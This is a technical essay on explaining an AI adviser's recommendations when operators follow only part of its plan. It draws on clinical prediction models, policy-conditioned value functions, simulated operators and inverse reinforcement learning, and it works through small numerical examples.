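| Will I die? | Patients receive them as in recent years | 43% |
| Will I die before I get one? | Patients receive them as in recent years | 34% |
| Will I be alive without one? | Patients receive them as in recent years | 5% |

All four are reasonable answers to a question about prognosis. Yet of 16 published models of death on dialysis, five ended follow-up at transplantation with no explanation of how this changed the meaning of the risk, and another five were published with no description of how transplants were handled.

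Leaving the condition out can be dangerous. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Its developers ignored statins that patients started after their risk assessment. A patient's low score may therefore reflect the statins that similar people went on to take, in which case it is a bad reason to withhold them. Similarly, a model of pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. These predictions assumed that past care would continue, while AI advisers' explanations usually assume that the advice will be followed, but in both cases the reader can't see the assumption. The paper recommends that developers tell users what a prediction assumes about treatment, and proposes adding this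 to TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, the field's tools for reporting and appraising prediction models.

Stating a prediction's condition helps only if the prediction was estimated under that condition. PREDICT, a heart-risk model from New Zealand, estimates one example patient's five-year risk at 15% if she takes blood pressure medication and 11% if she doesn't. The estimate is higher with medication because people who take it tend to have had worse health beforehand, in ways the model leaves out, not because the medication is harming her. Logs of operators who followed a whole plan could mislead in the same way if operators mostly follow plans in easy situations. An adviser with a good simulator can avoid this problem by running the plan in it.

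The medical problem is more like the grid when decisions are repeated. In *Risk-based decision making*, Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) consider high-risk births, where staff decide every hour whether to continue with a vaginal delivery or perform a caesarean. A forecast made at the start of labour could assume vaginal delivery throughout, or it could assume a rule, such as a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate stays below 110 beats per minute for three minutes or rises above 160. It could also fix only the first hour's decision and assume that staff then decide as they usually do. Luijken and colleagues also mention a proposal to fix the first decision and assume the best possible decisions afterwards, which is what Q^π does when π is optimal.

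A forecast based on usual care reflects how people really decide, but it holds only where staff have similar habits to those in the training data. A forecast that assumes a stated rule doesn't depend on those habits, which is probably the best practical argument for describing the AI's plan. Advice is supposed to change what people do, so if it works, forecasts based on their old behaviour can go out of date.

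van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a version of this for a simple case with one treatment, which everybody or nobody used to receive, and one yes-or-no patient characteristic. Suppose a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose who gets treated. Then the model has changed treatment only for patients to whom treatment makes no difference. By contrast, "3 points if you take A2 both times" stays true however operators respond to it.

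A stated condition also makes the explainer easier to check. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, require the risk predicted under a treatment to agree, on average, with the risk calculated at the next visit if the patient took the treatment and nothing else changed. One common kind of model fails this test because it counts the treatment's benefit twice. For example, a patient with a blood pressure of 140 asks about medication, and the model predicts a lower risk with it. At the next visit the patient is taking the medication and the reading is 130, so the model lowers the risk again. Sperrin and colleagues' first remedy is to keep using 140, the value without treatment, and they illustrate their models on the records of 4 million people in the UK. The same test could be used on a grid assistant. As long as the operator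 accepts every recommendation, the reward so far plus the forecast for the rest should stay level on average, since acceptance has an advantage of zero. If the total drifts, the forecast is wrong even for an operator who always accepts.

### What a stated condition leaves out

Adding a condition keeps a statement from being false, but it doesn't help an operator who won't meet the condition. In the two-step example, "3 points if you take A2 both times" is true even for an operator who rarely follows through, but it omits that the first step would leave them worse off.

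van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that makes this mistake. The hospital has been giving radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model of six-month survival from its records and keeps the therapy for patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it was helping. The predictions described survival with radiotherapy, and a label could have said so. It could not have told the hospital how long those patients would live without it. Checking the predictions afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the patients with poor predictions now die even sooner and the model still separates the two groups well.

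The explanation could be improved by describing both branches, 3 points if the operator follows the later recommendations and 1.5 if not. Operators who know their own habits can then work out whether the first step is worth taking. But ten later recommendations to accept or refuse produce 1,024 branches, and even more if a refusal can lead to several different actions, so a designer would have to pick the few refusals that matter most.

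The condition may also be hard to understand. "If you also do B and C" describes a fixed plan, but most policies react to events, so the real condition is "if you do whatever the AI recommends later". Staff on a maternity ward can read the heart-rate rule and decide whether they would follow it, but nobody can do this with a neural network. Luijken and colleagues expect that care professionals may hesitate to follow an algorithm through several decisions in a row. An operator at 8:00 may not know that the plan includes an expensive generator change at 9:30. Step-by-step forecasts could help if designers included the AI's later recommendations among the predicted events. An operator who saw an 80% chance of a generator change, and knew that the control room would refuse it, would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

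Another option is to end the forecast before the next decision, so that it needs no assumption about later choices. Luijken and colleagues include this option, with a risk for the next hour only. It works when the important outcomes come quickly. In the two-step example, though, it would show 0.5 points for the recommended action and 1 for the usual one, omitting the whole reason for the recommendation.

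Some conditions aren't under the reader's control. The dialysis patient first hears that the risk is 59–62%, assuming no transplants. The patient then asks, "what about my prognosis given that I may receive a kidney transplantation?" The doctor can answer 43% only because there are records of who received transplants and what happened to them afterwards.

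## Training the explanation module over a range of operator policies

A control room with a new AI adviser has no records like the dialysis doctor's, because no operator has yet accepted or refused its recommendations. But if the AI was trained in a simulator, as the grid assistant was, a designer could have simulated operators make the decisions in that simulator and record the results. An explanation module trained on those runs could predict what a recommendation will lead to when the operator won't follow all the later ones.

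*Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) describes a design for assistants that forecast how a person's situation will develop. A forecast can either assume that the person accepts a proposal or predict whether they will accept, change or reject it. Training over a range of operator policies makes those responses part of the prediction.

Nobody seems to have published an explanation module trained this way. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Its open questions include how to explain events the system's model missed and how to explain an agent's change of plan, but not what to tell a user who follows only part of the plan. The procedure below therefore combines published parts in a way that still needs testing.

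### The training procedure

The designer starts by defining a family of simulated operators. They could differ in how often they accept recommendations, how well they do when acting alone, how many steps ahead they plan, and which strategies they prefer out of habit, such as paying for generator changes early to avoid a tense afternoon. Let z stand for one operator's full set of traits. In state s, this operator accepts the recommendation with probability p_z(s) and otherwise follows their own habits, β_z, so the policy carried out is

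μ_z(a|s) = p_z(s) π(a|s) + (1 − p_z(s)) β_z(a|s)

A constant p gives the kind of partial adherence that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analysed. If p depends on the state, it can also represent an operator who accepts every cheap switching move but refuses most generator changes.

The outcome depends both on whether operators follow the AI and on what they do when they don't. Suppose two operators in the two-step example both accept the first recommendation and then ignore the AI. One returns to A1 out of habit and ends up with 1.5 points. The other looks one step ahead, sees that A2 now gives 2.5 points and A1 only 1, and takes A2 without advice, for a total of 3. The second operator needed help only with the first step, where A1 gives more points in the short run.

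Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw an operator z from the family and a starting state s.
2. Carry out an action a in s, whether or not this operator would have chosen it.
3. Run the simulation forward, with the AI making recommendations and μ_z choosing the actions.
4. Record the outcome o_h at each step h.
5. Adjust the explanation module so that its forecasts for s, a and z move closer to the recorded outcomes.

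The training objective is to make the following error as small as possible:

L(φ) = E[ Σ_h ( Ô_φ(h,s,a,z) − o_h )² ]

Here Ô_φ is the module's forecast for step h, φ is its adjustable weights, and E averages over operators, starting states, actions and the simulator's random events. Squared error is smallest when each forecast equals the average outcome. With enough runs and a large enough network, the module therefore learns the same step-by-step series as in Temporal Policy Decomposition, but computed for μ_z instead of π.

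Much of this objective already exists. In *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict the values of many policies by minimising its error over a distribution of policies. They used the successive policies of a learning agent and aimed to speed up its learning. Training over a family of human-like operators and using the predictions as explanations are both untested.

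Forcing the action in step 2 avoids a bias in logs of real use, which contain the outcomes of accepting the first recommendation only for operators who accepted it. Suppose each simulated operator accepts every recommendation, including the first, with the same probability p, and the designer draws p uniformly between 0 and 1. If the designer kept only the runs in which the operator chose to accept the first recommendation, more obedient operators would be over-represented, and the average p would be 2/3 instead of 1/2. A module without z as an input would then forecast 2.5 points for the first step, instead of the whole family's average of 2.25. The whole family's average is the right one for someone reading an explanation, because they haven't accepted anything yet.

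Designers may not need a fresh simulation for every operator. In Ruggeri and colleagues' learning rule, they could draw the imagined next action from μ_z instead of π:

G_h = o_t + γ Q_{h−1}(s_{t+1}, a′, z), where a′ is a draw from μ_z in state s_{t+1}

The same recorded step can then train the forecasts for every operator in the family. In the two-step example with p = 0.2, the target for the first step is 3 a fifth of the time and 1.5 otherwise, which averages to the correct value, 1.8. But with several traits and a realistic grid, the estimates would no longer fit in a table, so the convergence proof wouldn't apply.

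### One forecast for everyone, one for each operator, or a range

A designer still has to decide how the module should handle the operator's traits when it produces an explanation. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which describes assistants built around a predictive model of their user, suggests sampling, varying or averaging over user responses that remain uncertain. For an explanation module, averaging gives every operator the same number, and varying the responses gives a range. A designer who knows the operator's policy can give it to the module as an input instead. The table compares these choices with the original explanation for two operators in the two-step example whose usual course is worth 2.

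| Explanation of the first step | Operator with p = 0.2 (true value 1.8) | Operator with p = 0.8 (true value 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the AI's own plan | 3 | 3 |
| Averaged over p from 0 to 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Operator's policy as an input | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Range over the family | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |

Across the whole family, the averaged explainer halves the original explainer's average error, from 0.75 to 0.375. But it still favours the first step for every operator, including those with p below 1/3, just as an average learned from past operators' logs does.

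The average also depends on which operators the designer simulated, so a designer could make the same recommendation look good or bad without changing the AI or the grid. If p ranged from 0 to 0.6, the forecast would be 1.95, and the recommendation would look bad to everyone, including an operator who always follows through and would earn 3.

Running more training simulations doesn't remove the error of an explanation module that doesn't take the operator's policy as an input. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a predictor has an irreducible error if it doesn't take the action under consideration as an input, while an exact predictor that does take it has none. The same argument works with the operator's policy in place of the action. For the event "the operator collects the 2.5 points", the best single forecast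 for the whole family of policies is 50%. The paper measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. Averaged over all values of p, the divergence between the true probabilities and 50% is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19.

A *conditioned explainer*, which takes the operator's policy as an input, gives the right forecast if that input is right. In this example, an error in p produces an error 1.5 times as large in the forecast. If someone enters 0.4 for an operator whose true p is 0.2, the forecast is 2.1, and a bad step looks good again. The design therefore depends on finding out which policy the operator has, which is a separate problem.

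A conditioned explainer can be useful even before anyone solves that problem. The designer can run it for many values of p and report where the recommendation stops being worthwhile, for example "take the first step only if there is at least a one in three chance that you will take the second". This is more informative than the condition "if you take A2 both times", and it lets the operator, who knows most about p, judge its value. Such an explanation would be harder to write when operators differ in several traits, because the break-even point for adherence would then depend on their skill and habits.

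The range from 1.5 to 3 includes the usual 2, so the operator can't tell from it whether to take the first step, but can tell that the result depends on them. The range also distinguishes the two versions of the problem that Hüyük and Doshi-Velez constructed, which an explanation based on the AI's own plan could not do. In the version where A2 always earns 1.5 points, the range is 2.5 to 3, so every operator in the family gains from the first step and can decide to take it without knowing p.

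Ranges can become too wide to be useful, though. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example of the unfamiliar route, the return after accepting the first recommendation runs from about −98, for someone who then follows their old habits, to 98.1. This range shows that the route is dangerous, but not which operators are at risk. A designer could narrow it by leaving out unlikely operators, but that again requires some idea of who the real operators are.

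An explanation that shows a range of returns should also make clear whether the range reflects uncertainty about the operator or chance variation in a single operator's results. For example, an operator with p = 0.5 has an expected return of 2.25 points but always gets either 1.5 or 3.

### Giving a network a policy as input

A network can easily take a single number like p as input, but a real operator's policy covers thousands of situations. Around 2020, several research groups looked for ways to give a network a whole policy as input. They wanted to evaluate and improve machine policies without running each one, so a conditioned explainer could use only some of their results.

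In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a policy's return from a "fingerprint" of its behaviour. The fingerprint is the list of the policy's responses to a small set of artificial states, called *probing states*. These start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network so that the responses become more informative about the return. The network outputs probabilities for different bands of return, which would also let an explanation show how much the return depends on luck.

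In a problem with two states and two actions, Harb and colleagues sampled 40 random policies, trained the network on some of them and found that it could predict the values of the others. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they trained the network only on policies that scored 30 or less out of 100, then repeatedly adjusted new policies in whichever direction raised its prediction. With 20 probing states, the new policies reached near-optimal scores. When they gave the network each policy's weights as one long list instead, the method worked for the simplest policies but not for multi-layered ones.

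The pole experiment is only indirect evidence that this approach would work for an explainer. The network's predictions led to policies that scored well above those in the training data. But a network could rank policies correctly and still badly misestimate their returns, and an operator comparing a forecast with their usual course of action needs accurate estimates of those returns.

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines functions with a form closer to what an explanation needs. One of them, Q(s,a,θ), predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy whose weights are θ. This is the ordinary action value, except that the policy followed afterwards is an input instead of a fixed assumption. In a simulated swimming task, a simpler version without the state and action was good enough to train new policies from scratch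 with no further practice in the simulator. These policies were very simple, and they reached an average return of 297, compared with 225 for the best policy seen during training. With deeper networks, the method got similar results only in the easiest environments, and the paper lists large numbers of policy weights as a limitation.

Because a human operator has no list of weights to enter, Tang and colleagues' more useful option is to encode a policy from examples of what it does. Their system runs each state-action pair through the same small network and averages the results, so it can take any number of examples in any order. To make the encoding more informative, they can also train it to predict the policy's actions in other states or to place similar policies close together.

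They also tested accuracy on unseen policies directly, by generating 20,000 random policies for a simple two-dimensional walking task and training on part of the set. The average error was 1.78 on the training policies and 2.07 on the unseen ones, about 16% higher. These policies were small enough to use their raw weights as the input. In larger tasks, the choice of encoding greatly affected performance. On a simulated walker, adding raw weights to a standard learning algorithm cut its average return from 1,505 to 317, while adding encodings learned from state-action pairs raised it to between 1,931 and 2,203.

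*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) combined fingerprints with parameter-based value functions and found that a near-optimal policy's behaviour can be copied from its actions in very few learned probing states: three in the swimming task and five for a hopping robot. For a human operator, the probing states would become a questionnaire about what they would do in particular situations on the grid. Answering three to five questions would take very little effort, but people are unlikely to be as consistent as a small neural network. The learned states might also describe grids that couldn't exist, in which case designers would have to choose the questions from real situations.

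Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, used the policy to improve a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They attribute the benefit to the limited capacity of a learned model, since the same action has the same effect whoever takes it. A robot that jumps and a robot that walks pass through different states, and a model that can distinguish them can concentrate its accuracy on the states each one reaches. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, encodes the policy from the trajectory so far.

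Chen and colleagues tested this on 11 policies that were absent from the training data. The model with the encoding estimated their values more accurately than the model without it, and its advantage grew as the training data covered more varied policies. In three further tasks, the average normalised error was 0.21 with the encoding and 0.51 without. Adding the same kind of recurrent component to the model without the encoding only reduced its error to 0.37, so a larger network doesn't fully explain the difference. Removing the training goal that makes the encoding predict the policy's actions raised the error from 0.21 to 0.36, so the model benefits from an encoding that describes the policy.

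This approach matters most for AI advisers in fields without a good simulator. A grid assistant can already compute power flows, but nobody has equations for how a student's knowledge changes after a course. Designers in such fields would have to model the environment from data, and data from people who behave differently from one another would help.

More recent work suggests a simpler approach: learn the environment once and run each policy inside it. *WHALE* (2024) still conditions its world model on behaviour to help the model generalise. *WorldGym* (2025) uses a single video-based world model to estimate how often different robot policies will succeed on different tasks. With a model like this, the designer needs a simulated operator to run instead of a compressed fingerprint of the operator.

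### Asking a simulator instead of training a module

If a simulator is available, the system could also skip the training and run a simulation whenever somebody asks for an explanation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published example, AXIS, which was built for settings with several agents. When a user asks why a vehicle changed lanes, for example, a language model queries the simulator about what would happen if that vehicle stayed in its lane from a certain moment, or if another vehicle were absent. After each result, the language model either queries the simulator again or turns the results into an explanation.

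Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, some of which included irrational drivers. With every model, its explanations scored at least 7.7% higher on perceived correctness than those from other methods. They also improved predictions of a vehicle's goal by 23% with four of the five models. Another language model evaluated the explanations, so the study doesn't show how much they help people.

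AXIS requires a simulator that approximates the behaviour of every agent. If a designer treated the operator as one of those agents, with policy μ_z, the language model could query the simulator about what happens after a recommended switching move, and the result would include the refusal at 9:30. If the simulated operator always obeyed, the results would repeat the original error of assuming that recommendations are followed.

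Running simulations on request takes time, and an operator facing an overload can't wait long. Van der Waa and colleagues pointed out that simulating several policies at once in large state spaces takes a lot of computing. A trained module does most of its computing in advance. Which approach is better probably depends on how many operators and actions an explanation has to compare, and how quickly.

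### The cost in data

Training in advance can take a lot of simulation. Harb and colleagues ran 2,000 policies 500 times each on the swimming task, a million runs in total, to predict only the overall return from the start. An explanation module would also have to cover many starting states, actions and outcomes. Faccio and colleagues reported a higher return on the same task after only 100 policy evaluations, but they used simpler policies, so the amount of simulation needed depends heavily on how complicated the simulated operators are.

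There is good reason to keep the family of operator policies small, since four traits with ten levels each already give 10,000 kinds of operator. A network can interpolate between them, so it doesn't need to train on every one, but it helps to start with the traits that change the forecast most. In the two-step example, only the operator's choice at S2 matters after the first recommendation, so simulating differences in what operators do at S1 would add nothing to the explanation of that step.

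### Operators outside the training range

A conditioned explainer may fail for an operator unlike any in the simulated family. Tang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for a policy that their network has not trained on, and the bound gets looser as that policy moves away from a familiar one. Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of their policy encoding first grew as the new policy became more different from a training policy, then declined. An operator with a completely different way of running the grid could be in the range where the benefit is declining.

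Ordinary tests can miss this failure. *AnyGoal* (2026) considers a model trained on data from a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Because the state determines the action, the model can ignore the action and still make no errors on its training data. It then learns what happens under this policy rather than what each action does. An explanation module trained only on obedient operators could ignore z in the same way and still pass every test with an obedient operator.

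*AnyGoal* recommends testing models on familiar states and actions in combinations that the original policy never produced. A designer might apply this by training the explanation module on skilled operators who often refuse recommendations and unskilled operators who usually accept them, then testing it on unskilled operators who often refuse. A wrong forecast is likely to do the most harm with this last group, because their own decisions will replace the AI's better ones.

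### Simulated operators and real people

Good results on simulated operators would not show that the module works for people. The best reason for optimism comes from research on AI partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained agents for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must work together. They first trained a population of agents, each of which played with copies of itself, and kept early versions to represent less skilled cooks. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with the whole population. When it played with people, it scored higher than both agents trained by playing with copies of themselves and an agent trained with an imitation of human players.

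This suggests that variety can partly make up for a lack of realism. But a partner in the kitchen can watch the other cook and adjust, and many different responses may work, while an explanation at 8:00 has to give the probability of an overload before the operator has made any of the later decisions. If the simulated operators deviate too often, or at the wrong moments, that probability will be wrong even if they are varied enough to include someone like the real operator.

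Designers can make simulated people more realistic by training them on records of human behaviour. *AlignUSER* (2026) does this for online shoppers, to test recommender systems. A language model first learns to predict which page follows a user's action, and then compares the actions that people took with alternatives, so that its choices become more like human ones. Designers could simulate operators in the same way once a control room had recorded enough of their decisions, though rare emergencies, where explanations matter most, would provide the fewest examples.

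Those records would have to separate the support that the system proposed, the person's response, the action taken and the outcomes, as *Human-Oriented World Model* does. Without all four, a designer couldn't tell whether a line overloaded because the recommendation was bad or because the operator changed it. The paper's design also distinguishes predicted acceptance from the person's agreement. Even if the module predicts a 95% chance that an operator will refuse the generator changes at 9:30, the assistant should still ask.

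## Learning the operator's strategy, or asking for it

A conditioned explainer needs the operator's policy as an input. A designer could estimate this policy from the operator's past choices, infer the goals behind those choices, or let the operator describe the policy.

### Bayesian inference over strategy types

The simplest estimate starts with a short list of strategy types. Suppose there are two types of operator in the two-step example. After accepting the first recommendation, reliable operators follow the second with probability 0.9 and unreliable operators with probability 0.2. With no data on a new operator, the system gives each type a probability of one half. When the operator acts, the system updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results so that they add up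 to 1.

Suppose the operator follows through once and then fails to twice. A reliable operator would produce this record with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and an unreliable one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The probability that the operator is reliable is now 0.009/(0.009 + 0.128), or about 0.07.

| Record so far | Probability of the reliable type | Predicted follow-through | Value of the first step |
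|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.33 |
| One follow-through | 0.82 | 0.77 | 2.66 |
| One follow-through, one failure | 0.36 | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| One follow-through, two failures | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.87 |

The second failure lowers the value of the first step below the 2 points of the usual course, so the explanation stops supporting the recommendation.

Averaging the two follow-through probabilities works here because only one later decision matters. If the benefit depended on two later recommendations, the system would have to make a separate forecast for each type and then average them. Before any observations, the chance that an operator follows both is (0.81 + 0.04)/2, or about 43%. Squaring the average probability of 0.55 gives only 30%, because it ignores that an operator who follows one recommendation is more likely to be the reliable type.

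A bigger problem is an operator who fits neither type. If the true follow-through probability is 0.5, the first step is worth 2.25 points and is good advice. But 0.2 fits a half-and-half record better than 0.9 does, so with more data the system would become more certain that the operator is unreliable, and would undervalue the first step at 1.8 points. Designers can reduce this risk by including more types, or by allowing every probability between 0 and 1.

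### Learning when a person accepts advice

Records of acceptance are also easy to misread. Suppose an operator has taken the recommended action nine times out of ten, but would have chosen eight of those actions without advice. The operator and the AI disagreed only twice, and the operator followed the AI's advice in one of those cases. If the AI now recommends an expensive generator change that this operator would never order alone, 50% is a better estimate than 90% of the chance that the operator will accept it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) doesn't count a case as evidence of reliance if the person's first decision already matches the advice, since nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference.

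Many logs don't include the decision a person made before seeing the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group instead. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI's recommendation, and 10% of people who see it disagree, the advice has changed three quarters of the decisions it could have changed. That is a group average, so it could serve as a starting estimate for a new operator.

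*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) proposes a practice phase to learn about one person. The person decides each practice case and states their confidence. When the AI's advice contradicts the decision, the system records whether the person accepts the advice. A model trained on these records then predicts acceptance in new cases. People who are more confident in their own decision are less likely to change it, and their confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, so a log of how well they performed can't replace asking how confident they are.

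The same researchers' later paper, *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), also takes into account the confidence that the AI reports. It criticises Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of partial adherence for assuming that the probability of acceptance in a given state doesn't depend on the advice itself. If the criticism is right, a single acceptance probability p for each operator is too crude, because the same operator may accept a recommendation presented as 95% certain and refuse it at 70%.

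They also tested what happens when the acceptance model is wrong, using a heart disease task and simulated experts. The original model ranked an accepted recommendation above a rejected one more than nine times out of ten. They then paired the finished adviser with experts whose behaviour differed increasingly from the model. The advice helped less as the mismatch grew, and in some cases the expert would have done better alone. A trial run with each expert on practice cases prevented these losses, because an adviser that failed the trial was not used.

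An explanation module would need a stricter trial, which should check that people accept about 40% of the recommendations to which the model gives a 40% chance of acceptance. A model that doubled every probability, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 0.8, would still rank the recommendations correctly, but in the two-step example it would raise the forecast for an operator with p = 0.2 from 1.8 to 2.1. The trial should also include later steps of a plan. Wolczynski and colleagues studied independent decisions, where one diagnosis has no effect on the next patient, so their model never had to predict how people would act in a situation created by an earlier recommendation.

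### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* may be able to predict what operators do after they refuse a recommendation, which an acceptance model doesn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it, while the inverse method starts with recorded actions and looks for a reward that would make them sensible. The system can then plan with that reward to predict what the person would do in a new situation. For example, an operator who often pays for generator changes well before a line reaches its limit may be especially concerned about overloads, and knowing this would help predict their choices on a day unlike any in the log.

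Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined this idea with a model of acceptance. Participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, an AI recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or entering without it, which cost health points if a gunman was inside. In the model, a person with trust t accepts a recommendation outright with probability t. Otherwise they make their own choice, which matches the recommendation with probability q:

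P(take the recommended action) = t + (1 − t)q

The value of q depends on how much the person cares about health compared with time. After each choice, the system uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of that preference.

The formula implies that refusals are usually much more informative than acceptances. Take a person with t = 0.8, and suppose that q would be 0.9 if they cared mostly about health and 0.1 if they cared mostly about time. They would accept with probability 0.98 if they cared mostly about health and 0.82 if they cared mostly about time, so an acceptance is only weak evidence of which they care about. They would refuse with probability 0.02 or 0.18, a ninefold difference. A trusting operator can therefore work with an assistant for a long time without revealing much about what they would do alone.

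In an experiment with 24 students, the system began with no information about their preferences. Participants took the recommended action at about 36 of the 40 sites when the system adopted their inferred preferences as its own goal, compared with about 29 when it used those preferences only to predict their behaviour and about 28 when it inferred nothing. An explanation module would use the preferences for prediction, but Bhat and Shi compared trust, agreement and performance, so their results don't show how accurate the predictions were. In another experiment, with 30 students, the system began with an estimate based on earlier participants, and the three versions achieved similar levels of trust and agreement. Data from similar people may therefore be a good starting point, although students at one university are probably more alike than operators in different control rooms.

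Hüyük and Doshi-Velez asked whether inferred rewards can also show how a person plans. Their link score measures how much less often a planner would take one action if a later action became unavailable. They generated demonstrations in mazes, abstract problems with shortcuts and a traffic simulation, and varied how randomly the demonstrators acted. From these demonstrations they inferred rewards with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. They calculated link scores from the inferred rewards and compared them with the true scores.

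The scores became more accurate as the behaviour became more varied. A demonstrator who always takes the best route visits few states and doesn't reveal how much worse the other routes are. If the demonstrator chooses with some randomness, the frequencies of the choices show this. In this kind of model, the log of the ratio between two actions' frequencies is proportional to the difference in their value. An action chosen three times as often as another is therefore better by a definite amount, while one chosen every time could be better by any large amount. When the behaviour was almost completely random, the rewards could not be recovered. The link scores stayed accurate even then, because a random demonstrator isn't planning anything and recognising the randomness is enough.

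This is a problem for control rooms, where experienced operators probably follow similar procedures every day. The demonstrators were also simulated planners, much like those the method assumes. A real operator who follows a habit or a house rule might appear to have unusual goals.

### What an operator has never shown

If an operator has always refused the first step in the two-step example, the system has no data on what they do in S2. They might take A1 everywhere out of habit, or they might look only at the next reward and take A2 once in S2. As before, if each kind of operator accepted the first recommendation and then ignored the AI, the habitual one would end up with 1.5 points and the other with 3.

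Both take A1 in S1 every time, so another refusal is equally likely from either. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the system starts at 50% for each, it will still forecast 2.25 points after ten thousand refusals. The forecast depends entirely on the designer's initial guess, though it may look as if it was learned from a long record.

Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell, who introduced the method, with pointing out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and therefore fits any record. Less trivial rewards can also predict the same choices. A2 is the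 best plan in both of Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's versions of the two-step example, so the behaviour of an operator who always follows it doesn't reveal whether the first step was worthwhile only because of the second.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions can't be told apart using several kinds of data, even with unlimited data, and how much this ambiguity matters for the intended use of the result. For an explanation module, the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour after the recommended action. It matters a great deal if they differ only there, as with the two operators above.

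When more data from the same situations doesn't help, data from different situations can. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for agents who choose with some randomness, the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. A control room could vary the environment by giving operators a training exercise that starts in S2 or, on the grid, one that starts at 9:30 with the cheap switching move already made. One such exercise would distinguish the two operators better than years of refusals, if they behave in it as they would on shift.

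### Letting the operator name a strategy

Asking takes less effort than running an exercise, but general questions about reliance don't get very useful answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they took its advice. An operator may find it easier to describe a plan than to estimate a probability, and the system can simulate a plan directly.

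van der Waa and colleagues tried an early version of this in 2018, with their system for simulating a route that the user suggests. It translated the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and listed the consequences that one route had and the other did not. But because the simulated user drifts back to the agent's own policy, it did not fully represent a person with a different strategy.

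Their survey of 82 people doesn't show whether naming a strategy helps. Participants compared ready-made explanations in pairs and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. None of them proposed a strategy, and the contrasts they saw were with the agent's second-best action or policy.

Language models now let users describe strategies in ordinary words. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for an agent that controls two pumps connected to four water tanks. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at chosen levels, and each pump affects both. One language model identifies the kind of explanation the user wants. Others write any code needed for the explanation, check that the code matches the request, fix errors and explain the results.

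A user can propose a different strategy by fixing an action for a period, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts. They can also ask for a "more conservative" controller, which moves each pump only part of the way from its last setting to the agent's, such as 30% of the way at a factor of 0.3. This could also describe a cautious operator who makes smaller changes than the AI recommends. Or the user can name a completely different rule, such as an on-off controller, and a language model writes it as a program for the simulator to run.

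Kim and colleagues tested the system on 90 questions. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 identified the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time. They also requested ten rule-based policies in seven trials, with up to ten attempts at each policy. Adding the model that fixes errors reduced the number of attempts and failures. In one example, they asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. One tank's level had first moved the wrong way after its target changed. The opposite strategy reduced this problem but made it worse in another tank, so overall control suffered. That answer is useful to somebody considering the strategy, but Kim and colleagues did no study with users, so nobody knows whether it would improve their decisions.

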